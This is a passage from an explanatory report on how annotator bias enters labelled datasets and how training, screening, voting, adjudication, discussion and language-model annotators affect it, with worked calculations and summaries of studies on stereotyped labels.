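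Duan and colleagues also included cases on which Black and white participants in an earlier study had disagreed strongly. On these cases, even the plain version produced a considerable gap, with more predictions of reoffending for Black defendants. The gap was smallest among participants who saw predictions from a model constrained to make false predictions of reoffending about equally often for both races. However, the researchers report significant differences only between the version with model predictions and other versions with added prompts or feedback, not between it and the plain version. People may also have moved towards the model's answer without becoming less biased, and the effect would then last only as long as the feedback.

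Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking made more accurate and less strict predictions, but they treated Black and white defendants less equally. This is a reason to doubt that telling annotators to think harder will make them fairer, though it doesn't show that reflection causes bias, because the comparison was between different people.

### Training about prejudice

Nemani and colleagues recommend regular training and discussion to make annotators more aware of bias. The evidence for this kind of training comes mainly from psychology, where researchers often measure prejudice indirectly, using tests called implicit measures. In a typical test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. If they are quicker when "woman" and "nurse" share a key than when "man" and "nurse" do, the test records an association between women and nursing.

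Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change scores on implicit measures, but the effects were often weak, at less than 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.3, a randomly chosen person who had received the procedure would show less bias than one who hadn't only about 58% of the time. Even these effects may be inflated, according to the researchers' own checks. The procedures generally produced trivial changes in behaviour, which the changes in implicit scores didn't explain.

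Suppose training lowers annotators' implicit bias by $a$ standard deviations, and each standard deviation of implicit bias shifts their labels by $c$ standard deviations. By lowering implicit bias, the training then shifts the labels by $a \times c$. If $a$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1, the labels shift by only 0.03 standard deviations. If $c$ is zero, they don't shift at all, however much the training lowers implicit bias. Giving annotators an implicit test before and after a workshop therefore measures $a$, but the project needs to measure the change in labels.

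The meta-analysis wasn't about annotators, and most of its studies used brief procedures in a single session. Calvin Lai, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the participants were mostly university students and that the evidence couldn't yet distinguish between several explanations for the results. Longer training might do more. But annotation projects can last for weeks, and Jakobsen and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both measured effects only within one sitting, so there is little reason to assume that a workshop on the first day will still affect labels in the last batch. A project could check this by mixing matched texts into every batch.

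Lai also suggests giving people strategies to resist biasing influences around them. One such strategy could be the stronger hospital guideline's rule that annotators copy the word that gives a person's gender. Annotators may still associate nurses with women, but the rule makes them notice when they have no other basis for labelling a nurse as female.

Task designers can use reminders too. A checklist in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) includes the question of whether a task involves concepts or people likely to elicit stereotypical associations. A team that answers yes can change the task before annotators see it.

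### Screening annotators

A project can select annotators instead of trying to change how they label. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) accepted only US crowdworkers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%. Workers also had to label at least four of five test sentences correctly, to show that they understood the project's definition of sexism and weren't applying "overly subjective notions" of their own.

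Such a short test measures an annotator's accuracy only roughly. If each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses will pass about 19% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time will fail about 26% of the time. The test can also miss a specific preconception. If one of the five sentences describes women in a flattering but stereotyped way, an annotator who never recognises that kind of sexism can get that sentence wrong and still pass.

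*Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) proposes a more direct test. Each worker labels a text and, elsewhere in the task, a matched version with a different gender or race. A worker who gives both versions the same label counts as fair. The paper points out that people may give socially acceptable answers to prejudice questionnaires, and that researchers have questioned the effectiveness of implicit tests. Matched texts look like ordinary work, so annotators needn't know they're being tested for bias. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes the same method and suggests giving biased workers' labels less weight or discarding them.

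Identifying a biased worker takes many matched pairs. Suppose a worker labels 20 pairs and gives different labels in four of them. If two of the differences favour women and two favour men, the worker is probably just inconsistent. If all four favour men, that looks like bias, but four random differences would all favour the same group 12.5% of the time. A project that rejected everyone with this result would lose many people who were merely careless. Pooling the pairs from all workers would give a much better estimate of the overall gap between groups, even if it couldn't identify who was responsible.

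As in other uses of matched texts, an annotator who makes the same mistake on both versions will pass, and one who rightly labels a slur differently depending on who uses it may fail.

Any screening test can also change whose views the dataset represents. In an invented example, 30% of applicants hold a minority view of what counts as sexist. The test passes 40% of them and 80% of everyone else, so the minority's share of the annotators falls to about 18%. With five randomly chosen annotators per text, people with the minority view would form a majority on 16% of texts without the test and 4% with it. This improves the labels if the minority view is a misreading of a stated rule, but biases them if the project wants to know what the public considers sexist.

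A developer may not notice this drawback, because labels that reflect a narrower range of views are easier to predict. Jiang and colleagues found that language models did worse when they had to handle a wider range of annotators' views on sexism. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) offers preliminary evidence that combining the judgements of different kinds of people can reduce political bias, which is a reason not to select annotators who all think alike. A project that does screen annotators could still have some rejected applicants label a sample of the texts, to find out which labels the screening changed.

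## Several annotators and adjudication

Besides training and screening annotators, the standard advice is to give each text to several of them, combine their labels, and settle the disagreements. This helps less when the annotators make the same mistakes.

### What voting does to a group gap

Suppose each annotator mislabels 20% of texts about men and 40% of texts about women. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one annotator's mistake on a text doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. If each annotator has an error rate of $e$, a majority of three will be wrong when two or all three of them are:

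$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

The same reasoning works for larger groups.

| Annotators per text | Errors, texts about men | Errors, texts about women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% | 24.8 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% | 23.5 |

Voting lowers the error rate for both groups, but it does so faster for the group that annotators label more accurately, so the gap grows at first. A text about a woman is twice as likely as a text about a man to get the wrong label with one annotator, and about 21 times as likely with eleven. The gap falls just below the original 20 percentage points with 17 annotators per text.

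If annotators are wrong more than half the time, majority voting makes the labels worse. An error rate of 60% on texts about women rises to 64.8% with three annotators and 75.3% with eleven.

Voting works much better against a stereotype that few annotators hold. In the next table, eleven annotators label each text. Those who hold the stereotype mislabel 60% of texts about women, and all other error rates are 20%.

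| Annotators with the stereotype | Average gap before voting (points) | Gap after voting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 of 11 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| 6 of 11 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| 11 of 11 | 40.0 | 74.2 |

These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic for stereotypes, because annotators who share an assumption tend to be misled by the same words. In the extreme case, all the annotators misread the same 40% of texts about women, while their errors on texts about men are random. With eleven annotators, voting then leaves the error rate at 40% for texts about women but lowers it to 1.2% for texts about men, which nearly doubles the gap. Real errors probably lie between these two cases. In the enISEAR emotion data, voting lowered the error rates for both men's and women's texts but left a gap of about five percentage points.

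### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives everyone equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and weights the votes accordingly. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, explain that methods of this kind assume one true label per text and treat disagreement as error. The probability of all the observed labels is then:

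$$L = \prod_i \sum_t q_t \prod_j r_j(t, y_{ij})$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gives to text $i$, and $q_t$ is the share of texts whose true label is $t$. $r_j(t, y)$ is how often annotator $j$ gives the label $y$ when the true label is $t$, such as labelling a "neutral" text "rude". The method searches for the values of $q$ and $r$ that maximize $L$. A program can start by treating the majority labels as true, calculate each annotator's error rates from them, use those rates to reweight the votes, and repeat until the results stop changing.

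In an invented example, one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The most accurate annotator labels a sentence "rude" and the others label it "neutral". If the two labels are equally common, the weight for "rude" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the weight for "neutral" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The weights therefore favour "rude" by about eight to one, although the majority chose "neutral".

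Using several annotators can correct for one careless or prejudiced person, because that person's labels differ from everyone else's, but not for an error that most annotators share. Suppose eleven annotators label 100 sentences that don't state anyone's gender, 50 about a nurse and 50 about a visitor. Nine label every nurse "feminine" and every visitor "not stated". The other two correctly label everyone "not stated".

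To label all 100 sentences "not stated", the model must estimate that the nine annotators are wrong half the time. But the formula assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, and nine annotators with that error rate would all agree on a sentence only once in 256 times. Here they agree on every sentence. The labels fit far better if the nurses really are feminine and the nine annotators make no errors, so the model outputs the stereotype as the true label and assigns the two correct annotators a high error rate.

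When annotators share an assumption, more labels from the same kind of annotator only strengthen the conclusion it leads to. The project needs other information, such as test sentences with known answers, written by someone who doesn't share the assumption. NUTMEG, a 2025 method described by Xu and Jurgens, estimates a separate label for each demographic group of annotators. This can show where groups differ, but labels based on an assumption that all the groups share would still appear correct.

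### Whose labels lose the vote

The formula for the chance of a wrong majority also gives the chance that a minority opinion wins the vote. If 20% of annotators hold a view, it will win 10.4% of the time in a majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators and 1.2% of the time among eleven. Voting suppresses the view at the same rate whether it is a mistake or the informed judgement of people who know the dialect.

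*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* reports the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels in eight tasks. The majority labels represented most annotators about equally well for joy, and to some extent for sadness. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For positive or negative sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. Each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, so these figures probably overstate the agreement.

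A low kappa may reflect carelessness rather than a distinct point of view. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, which may affect an emotion like disgust. The sentiment data provide better evidence of a social difference because the annotators reported their backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

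The racial difference is small compared with the variation within each group. Given the published standard deviations, a randomly chosen white annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The p-value may also be too low. The test used about 2,390 scores, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so some people may have been counted more than once.

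Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The researchers emphasise this boundary, but on the other 545 at least one worker labelled the post normal.

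Workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two workers' highlights as the number of words that both marked divided by the number that either marked. On posts in dispute between "hate speech" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This suggests that many workers noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they made a post hate speech or only offensive.

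The title claims more than the data can show. A "minority" here is an annotator whom the other two outvoted on a particular post, and the same person may be in the majority on the next. HateXplain contains no information about annotators' backgrounds, so it can't show whether one social group is outvoted more often than others.

The researchers also tested whether training a model differently can recover the information lost in a majority vote. They trained BERT, an early language model, in three ways: on the majority labels, on the proportion of workers who chose each label, and with a separate predictor for each of 106 workers.

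| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Individual workers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The confidence figures cover only the posts in dispute between "hate speech" and "offensive".

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of these methods solves the problem and that projects need to change the annotation itself. But the accuracy figures are a poor test of whether a model represents dissenting workers, because the majority label still counts as correct and a model that predicted the dissenter's label would be marked wrong. Even a randomly chosen worker from a two-to-one split would match the majority only 67% of the time. The model with individual predictors also averaged them to produce its final answer, which is another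 way of combining votes. However, it was much less confident when it was wrong, so a moderation team could use its uncertainty to decide which posts a person should check.

Majority labels can also tend in different directions depending on whom a text is about, as Davani and colleagues found for groups that are stereotyped differently. This pattern could come from the texts themselves as well as from majority voting.

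### Sending split votes to an expert

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. About 200 of them had labels that might need combining. Researchers used majority voting in 34% of these papers and had a skilled person settle the labels in 14%. Only two papers (1%) reported a reliability model. In 46%, researchers explained how they arrived at the final labels unclearly or not at all.

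The review covers papers available by November 2022, mostly from leading venues, so practice elsewhere may be worse. One person assigned all the labels in the review because the project couldn't afford a second expert, though he checked his labels repeatedly.

EDOS, a collection of 20,000 comments from Reddit and the social network Gab for training software to detect sexism, is an unusually careful example of adjudication. For *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) hired 19 annotators who all identified as women, partly to reduce implicit bias. Each had passed a 200-comment test and been trained in detailed guidelines. Three annotators labelled each comment as sexist or not sexist. If they disagreed, the comment went to an expert team of two of the researchers and two of the most experienced annotators.

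This procedure gives a lone dissenter's label more weight than a majority vote does. A single annotator who recognises a backhanded compliment as sexist can send it to an expert. But if all three annotators overlook it, "not sexist" becomes the final label without review.

Kirk and colleagues later found mistakes in the finished labels. They had invited other research teams to build classifiers and test them on 4,000 comments. The ten best systems all disagreed with the final label on 162 of these. Two of the researchers reread 100 of the 162 and judged the systems wrong on 76 and the label wrong on 24. Of those 24 comments, 17 were sexist but labelled not sexist, and seven were not sexist but labelled sexist.

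In this sample, "not sexist" labels were less reliable than "sexist" ones. Of the 100 comments, 41 had the label "not sexist", and the researchers overturned 17 of those labels (41%). They overturned seven of the 59 "sexist" labels (12%). Annotators often missed stereotypes in the form of speculation, such as a theory about why women choose certain partners. The comments wrongly labelled "sexist" included insults aimed at one woman that didn't refer to her gender.

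These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers checked only the comments that every leading system had failed on. They also considered nine of the 24 mistakes possible grey areas. They didn't report how many of the wrong labels had been unanimous, so some may be errors by the experts who settled split votes.

Comparing labels with software output in this way can reveal unanimous mistakes, but it is likely to miss the most consistent ones. If annotators always overlook a certain stereotype, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to overlook it too. Its output will then match the wrong label, so nobody will have a reason to look at the comment again.

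### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Adjudication has a clear advantage over voting when errors are independent. Suppose three annotators label each text and an expert correctly settles every disagreement. A wrong label survives only if all three make the same mistake, which happens with probability $e^3$, where $e$ is each annotator's error rate. With error rates of 20% for texts about men and 40% for texts about women, the final error rates are 0.8% and 6.4%. The gap falls from 20 points to 5.6, whereas a majority vote of three would raise it to 24.8.

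A shared assumption removes most of this advantage. Suppose a word like "nurse" misleads all three annotators in 25% of the texts about women, and each independently mislabels 20% of the rest. Each annotator's overall error rate for women is still 25% + 0.75 × 20% = 40%. The expert labels every disputed text correctly but never sees the 25% on which all three annotators make the same mistake, so the final error rate is 25% + 0.75 × 0.8% = 25.6%. The rate for men is still 0.8%, so the gap grows to 24.8 points.

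High agreement can make the problem worse, because the expert reviews fewer texts. Klie and colleagues mention that projects can save time by automatically accepting texts on which the annotators agree. This is sensible for random errors, but it means the expert doesn't check the texts most likely to contain errors the annotators share.

A project can deal with this by sending the expert a random sample of unanimous texts along with the split ones. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 texts to estimate an error rate, while the median in the papers they reviewed was 200. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Detecting a difference in error rates between two groups takes more texts. With 500 texts about women and 500 about men, and error rates near 5% in both, the margin for the difference is about 2.7 points.

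Who checks the labels matters as much as how many they check. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, places and organisations. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later reviewed the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 should have been accurate to within about three points. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as an unrepresentative sample, a different standard, or checkers who approved labels too readily.

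For the hospital sentences, the checker should know the rule about evidence and label each sentence before seeing the annotators' answers. The sample should include enough nurses and engineers to compare the two. If the annotators recorded the word they used to decide each person's gender, the team can also search all the unanimous labels for people whose only evidence was "nurse", which is faster and more complete than sampling.

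### Letting annotators discuss

Annotators can also settle disagreements among themselves. One person may explain what the others have overlooked, but the others may also keep arguing until the only person who was right gives in.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested structured discussion with 316 crowdworkers. The two tasks were to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic and whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers first labelled texts alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Group members exchanged arguments under pseudonyms in two rounds of online chat, then each privately gave a final answer, which could be "irresolvable".

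Two smaller groups of workers reconsidered their labels without a discussion, and only one of these groups was told how others had voted. Only workers who had discussed the texts became significantly more accurate, so neither a second look nor knowing the votes explains the improvement.

The accuracy results come from only 25 sentences in the task about people and places, because the sarcasm task had no agreed answers. The comparison sets had only 26 and 24 workers. The researchers also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

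Groups adopted the majority's original answer about half the time. The other cases include groups that stayed divided as well as groups that the dissenter persuaded, so the result doesn't show how often a lone dissenter won over the group.

The task about people and places resembles the problem with the nurse. Workers were supposed to use only what the sentence stated, but some filled in missing information. Several later said that other members of their group had pointed out these assumptions. Groups were more likely to settle on the correct answer when they gave missing context as a reason for disagreeing, and less likely to agree at all when they gave a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Discussion therefore seems most useful when a clear rule exists and someone in the group notices that the others have broken it. If all three members make the same assumption, they have no disagreement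 to discuss.

Mixing people with different views may make such objections more likely. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020), in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, tested this in two randomised experiments. In the first, 392 workers sorted artificial faces into two styles, after training had taught some of them to notice skin colour and others hair colour. Workers who discussed the faces with someone trained differently did slightly better than those who worked alone, though the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.057). Workers in these mixed pairs did no better than workers paired with someone trained the same way.

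In the second experiment, 331 liberal and conservative workers decided whether political statements were facts or opinions. People tend to regard statements that suit their own side as factual. Discussion didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether the partner was from the other side or the same one. Workers had at most two minutes per statement and exchanged fewer than three messages on average, so they hardly had time to understand each other, and the results may not apply to longer discussions. The researchers measured overall accuracy but not whether discussion made workers favour their own side less.

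Discussion can produce strong agreement even when there is no correct answer. Annenberg School for Communication's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree* describes an experiment by Centola and Guilbeault in which people decided which controversial images should stay on Facebook. People who worked alone agreed on 38% of the images. In networks where each person learned only an immediate partner's decisions, agreement was nearly perfect, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 23 percentage points. This result is useful for a platform that wants a standard both parties can accept, but it doesn't show that the decisions became more accurate or treated the people in the images more fairly.

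Showing annotators how others voted can spread a bias. In their 2022 experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, Duan and colleagues told some participants what the majority of earlier participants had predicted. This group's final judgements were the harshest of any version of the task, and significantly harsher than in most of the others. The earlier participants had been relatively harsh, and the group seems to have moved towards their predictions, for Black and white defendants alike. A project that wants arguments instead of conformity should collect independent labels first and keep them, so that it can check which way the discussion moved people.

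### Keeping the individual labels

Nobody can recover annotators' disagreements from a dataset that contains only final labels. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* describes three ways to publish more detail: the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's labels under an anonymous code, or those labels together with information about the annotators' backgrounds or beliefs.

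Vote shares alone don't show whether the same annotators are outvoted each time. Suppose five people label 100 posts and the vote is three to two every time. If the same two people are always outvoted, they probably have a different standard. If the minority changes from post to post, the disagreement looks more like chance. The published shares are identical in both cases, but labels with annotator codes let researchers tell them apart. With the annotators' backgrounds as well, researchers can test whether a social group is outvoted more often than others, which they can't do with HateXplain.

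Developers can also train models on the individual labels. Xu and Jurgens describe models that predict each annotator's answer separately, and others that place annotators with similar habits close together. The second kind works better when each person has labelled only a few texts. In jury learning, an approach from 2022, a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, such as six women and six men, and the model predicts how its members would vote. This makes it clear whose views the developer chose to count, whereas in a majority vote that depends on who happened to sign up.

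Individual labels don't always reflect stable opinions, however. Xu and Jurgens cite 2025 research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time when they judged the same material again. Two people with the same views and this level of inconsistency would disagree about 25% of the time. A project should ask annotators to label some texts twice before treating disagreement as a difference in values. If annotators contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise.

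Using information about annotators' backgrounds can also threaten their privacy and lead models with little data about a group to rely on stereotypes of its members. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that posts are about, but warn that reading abuse of one's own group is harmful. They call for fair pay, content warnings, mental-health support and a real choice about taking part.

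### When a project needs one answer

Many uses of labelled data require a single decision. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Kirk and colleagues therefore asked their annotators to apply one definition of sexism instead of their own opinions. They acknowledge that the definition reflects mostly Western, English-speaking views and that people may legitimately define sexism differently.

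A dataset that needs one final label for each item can still keep the individual labels. Kirk and colleagues published both, with a code for each annotator, so a platform that disagrees with their way of settling disputes can combine the labels differently. In a hypothetical case, three of ten annotators belong to the group that a post is about, and all three call the post hateful, while the other seven don't. A majority vote would leave the post up, but a rule that gave enough extra weight to members of the group would remove it. The individual labels let the platform see how many posts the choice of rule affects and whose objections it would override, though they can't determine which rule is better.

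For a question of fact, keeping every label can preserve an error. In the hospital example, four annotators label the nurse a woman and one chooses "not stated". A model trained on those proportions will learn that the nurse is 80% likely to be a woman. But the four annotators are wrong, because under the guidelines a label must record what the sentence states. Their labels are still worth keeping, because if each of them copied "nurse" as the evidence, the team can find the cause and correct every similar label, including the ones on which all five agreed.

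## Language models as annotators and assistants

The hospital team could replace its five annotators with a language model, or have them review labels it suggests. Either would save work, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may make the same assumptions. Matched texts are a practical way to check for this, because a model can label thousands of pairs cheaply.

### Names and dialect

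In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these three.

The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions. In one, a person gives their name and says they enjoy quiet moments at home and that routine suits them. Törnberg inserted first names that are distinctive of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people in the US, 40 for each group. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or self-disciplined. For the second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages, each with the same content in Standard American English and African American English. This time the models answered 16 questions.

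The table shows gaps averaged across the 19 models. Each gap is the share of "yes" answers for the Black name or African American English, minus the share for the White name or Standard American English. A gap of −0.060 means six fewer "yes" answers per 100 texts.

| Question | Gap from a Black name | Gap from African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
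| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |

The effects of names were small. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group, only 116 (4%) showed a statistically significant gap. The direction of the effects was more consistent, with 18 of the 19 models rating people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Asian names made models more likely to call someone intelligent (+0.043) but less likely to call them sociable (−0.040) or confident (−0.036), which matches a familiar stereotype. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because the models were probably trained on similar text and were all given the same names. Some names also suggest things besides race. For example, the Black names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may make a person seem older.

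The models also had no "not stated" option, although an introduction about quiet evenings gives no information about intelligence. Forcing a choice may have made them rely on the name more than they would have under guidelines that allowed that answer.

Dialect had much larger effects. Some of the gap in professional tone could come from the question itself, because a company might define professional tone as Standard American English. That definition would put speakers of other dialects at a disadvantage, but a model that applied it would be following the guidelines. The lower ratings for intelligence (−0.179) are harder to defend, since the content was the same. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, linked 22% of the introductions in African American English to prison and none of those in Standard American English.

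The size of the dialect gaps is less certain than their direction. Törnberg added features of African American English wherever the grammar allowed, so the texts may contain more of them than people normally use. The models also read both dialects in the same batch, which could have widened the gaps. A third version in informal Standard American English would help separate the models' reaction to the dialect from their reaction to casual writing. The study had no human annotators, so it can't show whether the models were more or less biased than the people they might replace.

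### The reversal on hireability

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, and the gap was larger for Arab names (+0.076). *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) also reports that models favoured people with an African-American background in decisions. In contrast, studies that send employers matched job applications have found fewer callbacks for minority names.

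Both works suggest that developers may have overcorrected. Discrimination by name in hiring is well known and easy to test, so companies have good reason to train their models against it. Törnberg didn't compare the models with versions from before this training, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. But it would explain why there was no similar correction for dialect, which lowered hireability about ten times as much as a Black name raised it. A company that tested only names would conclude that its model slightly favours Black applicants.

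### What a small check can miss

Researchers often check a model by comparing its labels with human labels on a small sample. Törnberg argues that this is unlikely to reveal such gaps, and a rough calculation supports this for names. If a sample contains 100 texts with Black names and 100 with White names, and about half of each get a "yes", the margin of error for the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the sample is too small to detect a six-point gap reliably. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,100 texts per group. Matched texts need a smaller sample, because the two versions of each text differ only in the name.

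A gap as large as the one for professional tone would show up in a handful of texts, but only if someone compared the dialects. If 10 of 200 texts are in African American English and the model mislabels eight of them, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only four points. If the human annotators judge the dialect the same way the model does, its measured accuracy doesn't fall at all.

### Gender, emotion and assigned identities

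Earlier models also applied stereotypes about emotion. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave five models 7,586 descriptions of emotional events, such as a serious argument with a dear person. The models had to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. They answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women, and "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. The models were versions of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, so these figures don't describe current models.

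The people who wrote the descriptions had also reported their emotions. The researchers used these first-party labels to check one model, Llama 2 13B.

| Emotion and role | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, as a man | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Anger, as a woman | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Sadness, as a man | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Sadness, as a woman | 0.46 | 0.98 |

When assigned the role of a man, the model correctly labelled nearly all the angry events, but about half of its "anger" labels were wrong. When assigned the role of a woman, it missed half of the angry events and used "sadness" far too often. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the model's answers followed stereotypes rather than people's actual experiences. The comparison shows that the assigned gender led to errors, but it can't show whether men feel angry more often than women in general, because the original survey asked people for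 an example of each emotion.

The instructions may have encouraged the stereotypes, since one version told the model to stay true to the "characteristics and attributes" of its role. The classifiers in Smirnov and colleagues' study had a different task, labelling texts without being told the author's gender.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) reports a similar test of 17 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, that labelled hate speech in 5,000 Bangla comments. The researchers told each model that it was an annotator with a certain identity, such as female or Muslim, then repeated the task with a contrasting identity. The share of labels that changed ranged from 0.86% for one model switched between "female" and "not female" to 31.45% for another switched between "journalist" and "not journalist".

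The researchers treat any such change as bias. But real annotators from different groups sometimes disagree, so the model might also be imitating those differences. The rate doesn't show which way the labels moved. It isn't a group gap, because the identity described the annotator rather than the people in the comments. Stable labels also weren't necessarily good. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model with the 0.86% rate, had an F1 score of only about 0.41 against the human labels.

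### Models and tests from later in 2026

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested dialect with real tweets, which avoids the problem of invented examples. A language model translated 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard American English and then back. Six publicly downloadable models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labelled the sentiment of all three versions. None of the six was from 2026.

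To reduce the effect of poor translations, the researchers looked only at tweets for which a model gave the same label to the original and the version translated back. Even then, the Standard American English version got a different label for 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model.

The top of that range probably reflects unstable labels more than dialect. Based on the published figures, Llama 3.1 70B seems to have changed its label for roughly 47% of tweets between the two versions in African American English, and for 53% between the original and the standard version. For Gemma 3, the model with the most consistent labels, these figures are about 3% and 15%, so dialect is a much better explanation there.

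These rates don't show which dialect got the more negative labels. However, an older classifier that the researchers used to check the translations labelled 19% of the original tweets positive, compared with 25% of the standard versions. The difference could be bias against the dialect, but the translation may also have made some tweets friendlier.

More recent models can still fill in what a text leaves out. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people, such as someone who had joined a community choir, and gave these people the names of 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot determine" otherwise.

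GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17% of these texts but never gave one for an invented name. The other two models always chose "cannot determine". Of the occupations, ages and countries Luna supplied, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so almost all of them would have passed a check against an encyclopedia.

All three models sometimes guessed gender, for ordinary names as well as famous ones. Luna did so in 32% of the texts, Claude in 14% and Gemini in 7%. The guideline may partly explain this, because a first name could count as a clear implication of gender. The archive guidelines that Havens and colleagues used avoided this ambiguity by excluding names as evidence of gender.

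The problem got worse when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. Luna then guessed gender in 50% of the texts and filled in a famous person's occupation in 26%. Wang and Song suggest that the model took accuracy to mean being right about the world rather than about the text. They didn't compare names associated with different racial groups, so we can't tell from their results whether the gaps in Törnberg's study have narrowed.

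### People who review suggestions

Having people check a model's labels is safer than relying on the model alone only if they notice its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 2,784 crowdworkers in the US did this. For each of ten tables from company reports, the workers saw a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI" and decided whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

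They randomly varied three things:

- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether workers had to enter the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus meaningfully changed how well people judged the other seven. Workers who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

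People's attitudes mattered more. Those who had expressed a more favourable view of AI in a separate survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptical workers were more accurate overall, but rejected more correct suggestions.

The type of error had the largest effect on whether workers caught it. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules to recognise. The task had nothing to do with social groups, but stereotyped labels may resemble the errors that required knowing the rules. To reject "feminine" for the nurse, a reviewer has to remember that a job doesn't count as evidence, even though the label looks plausible.

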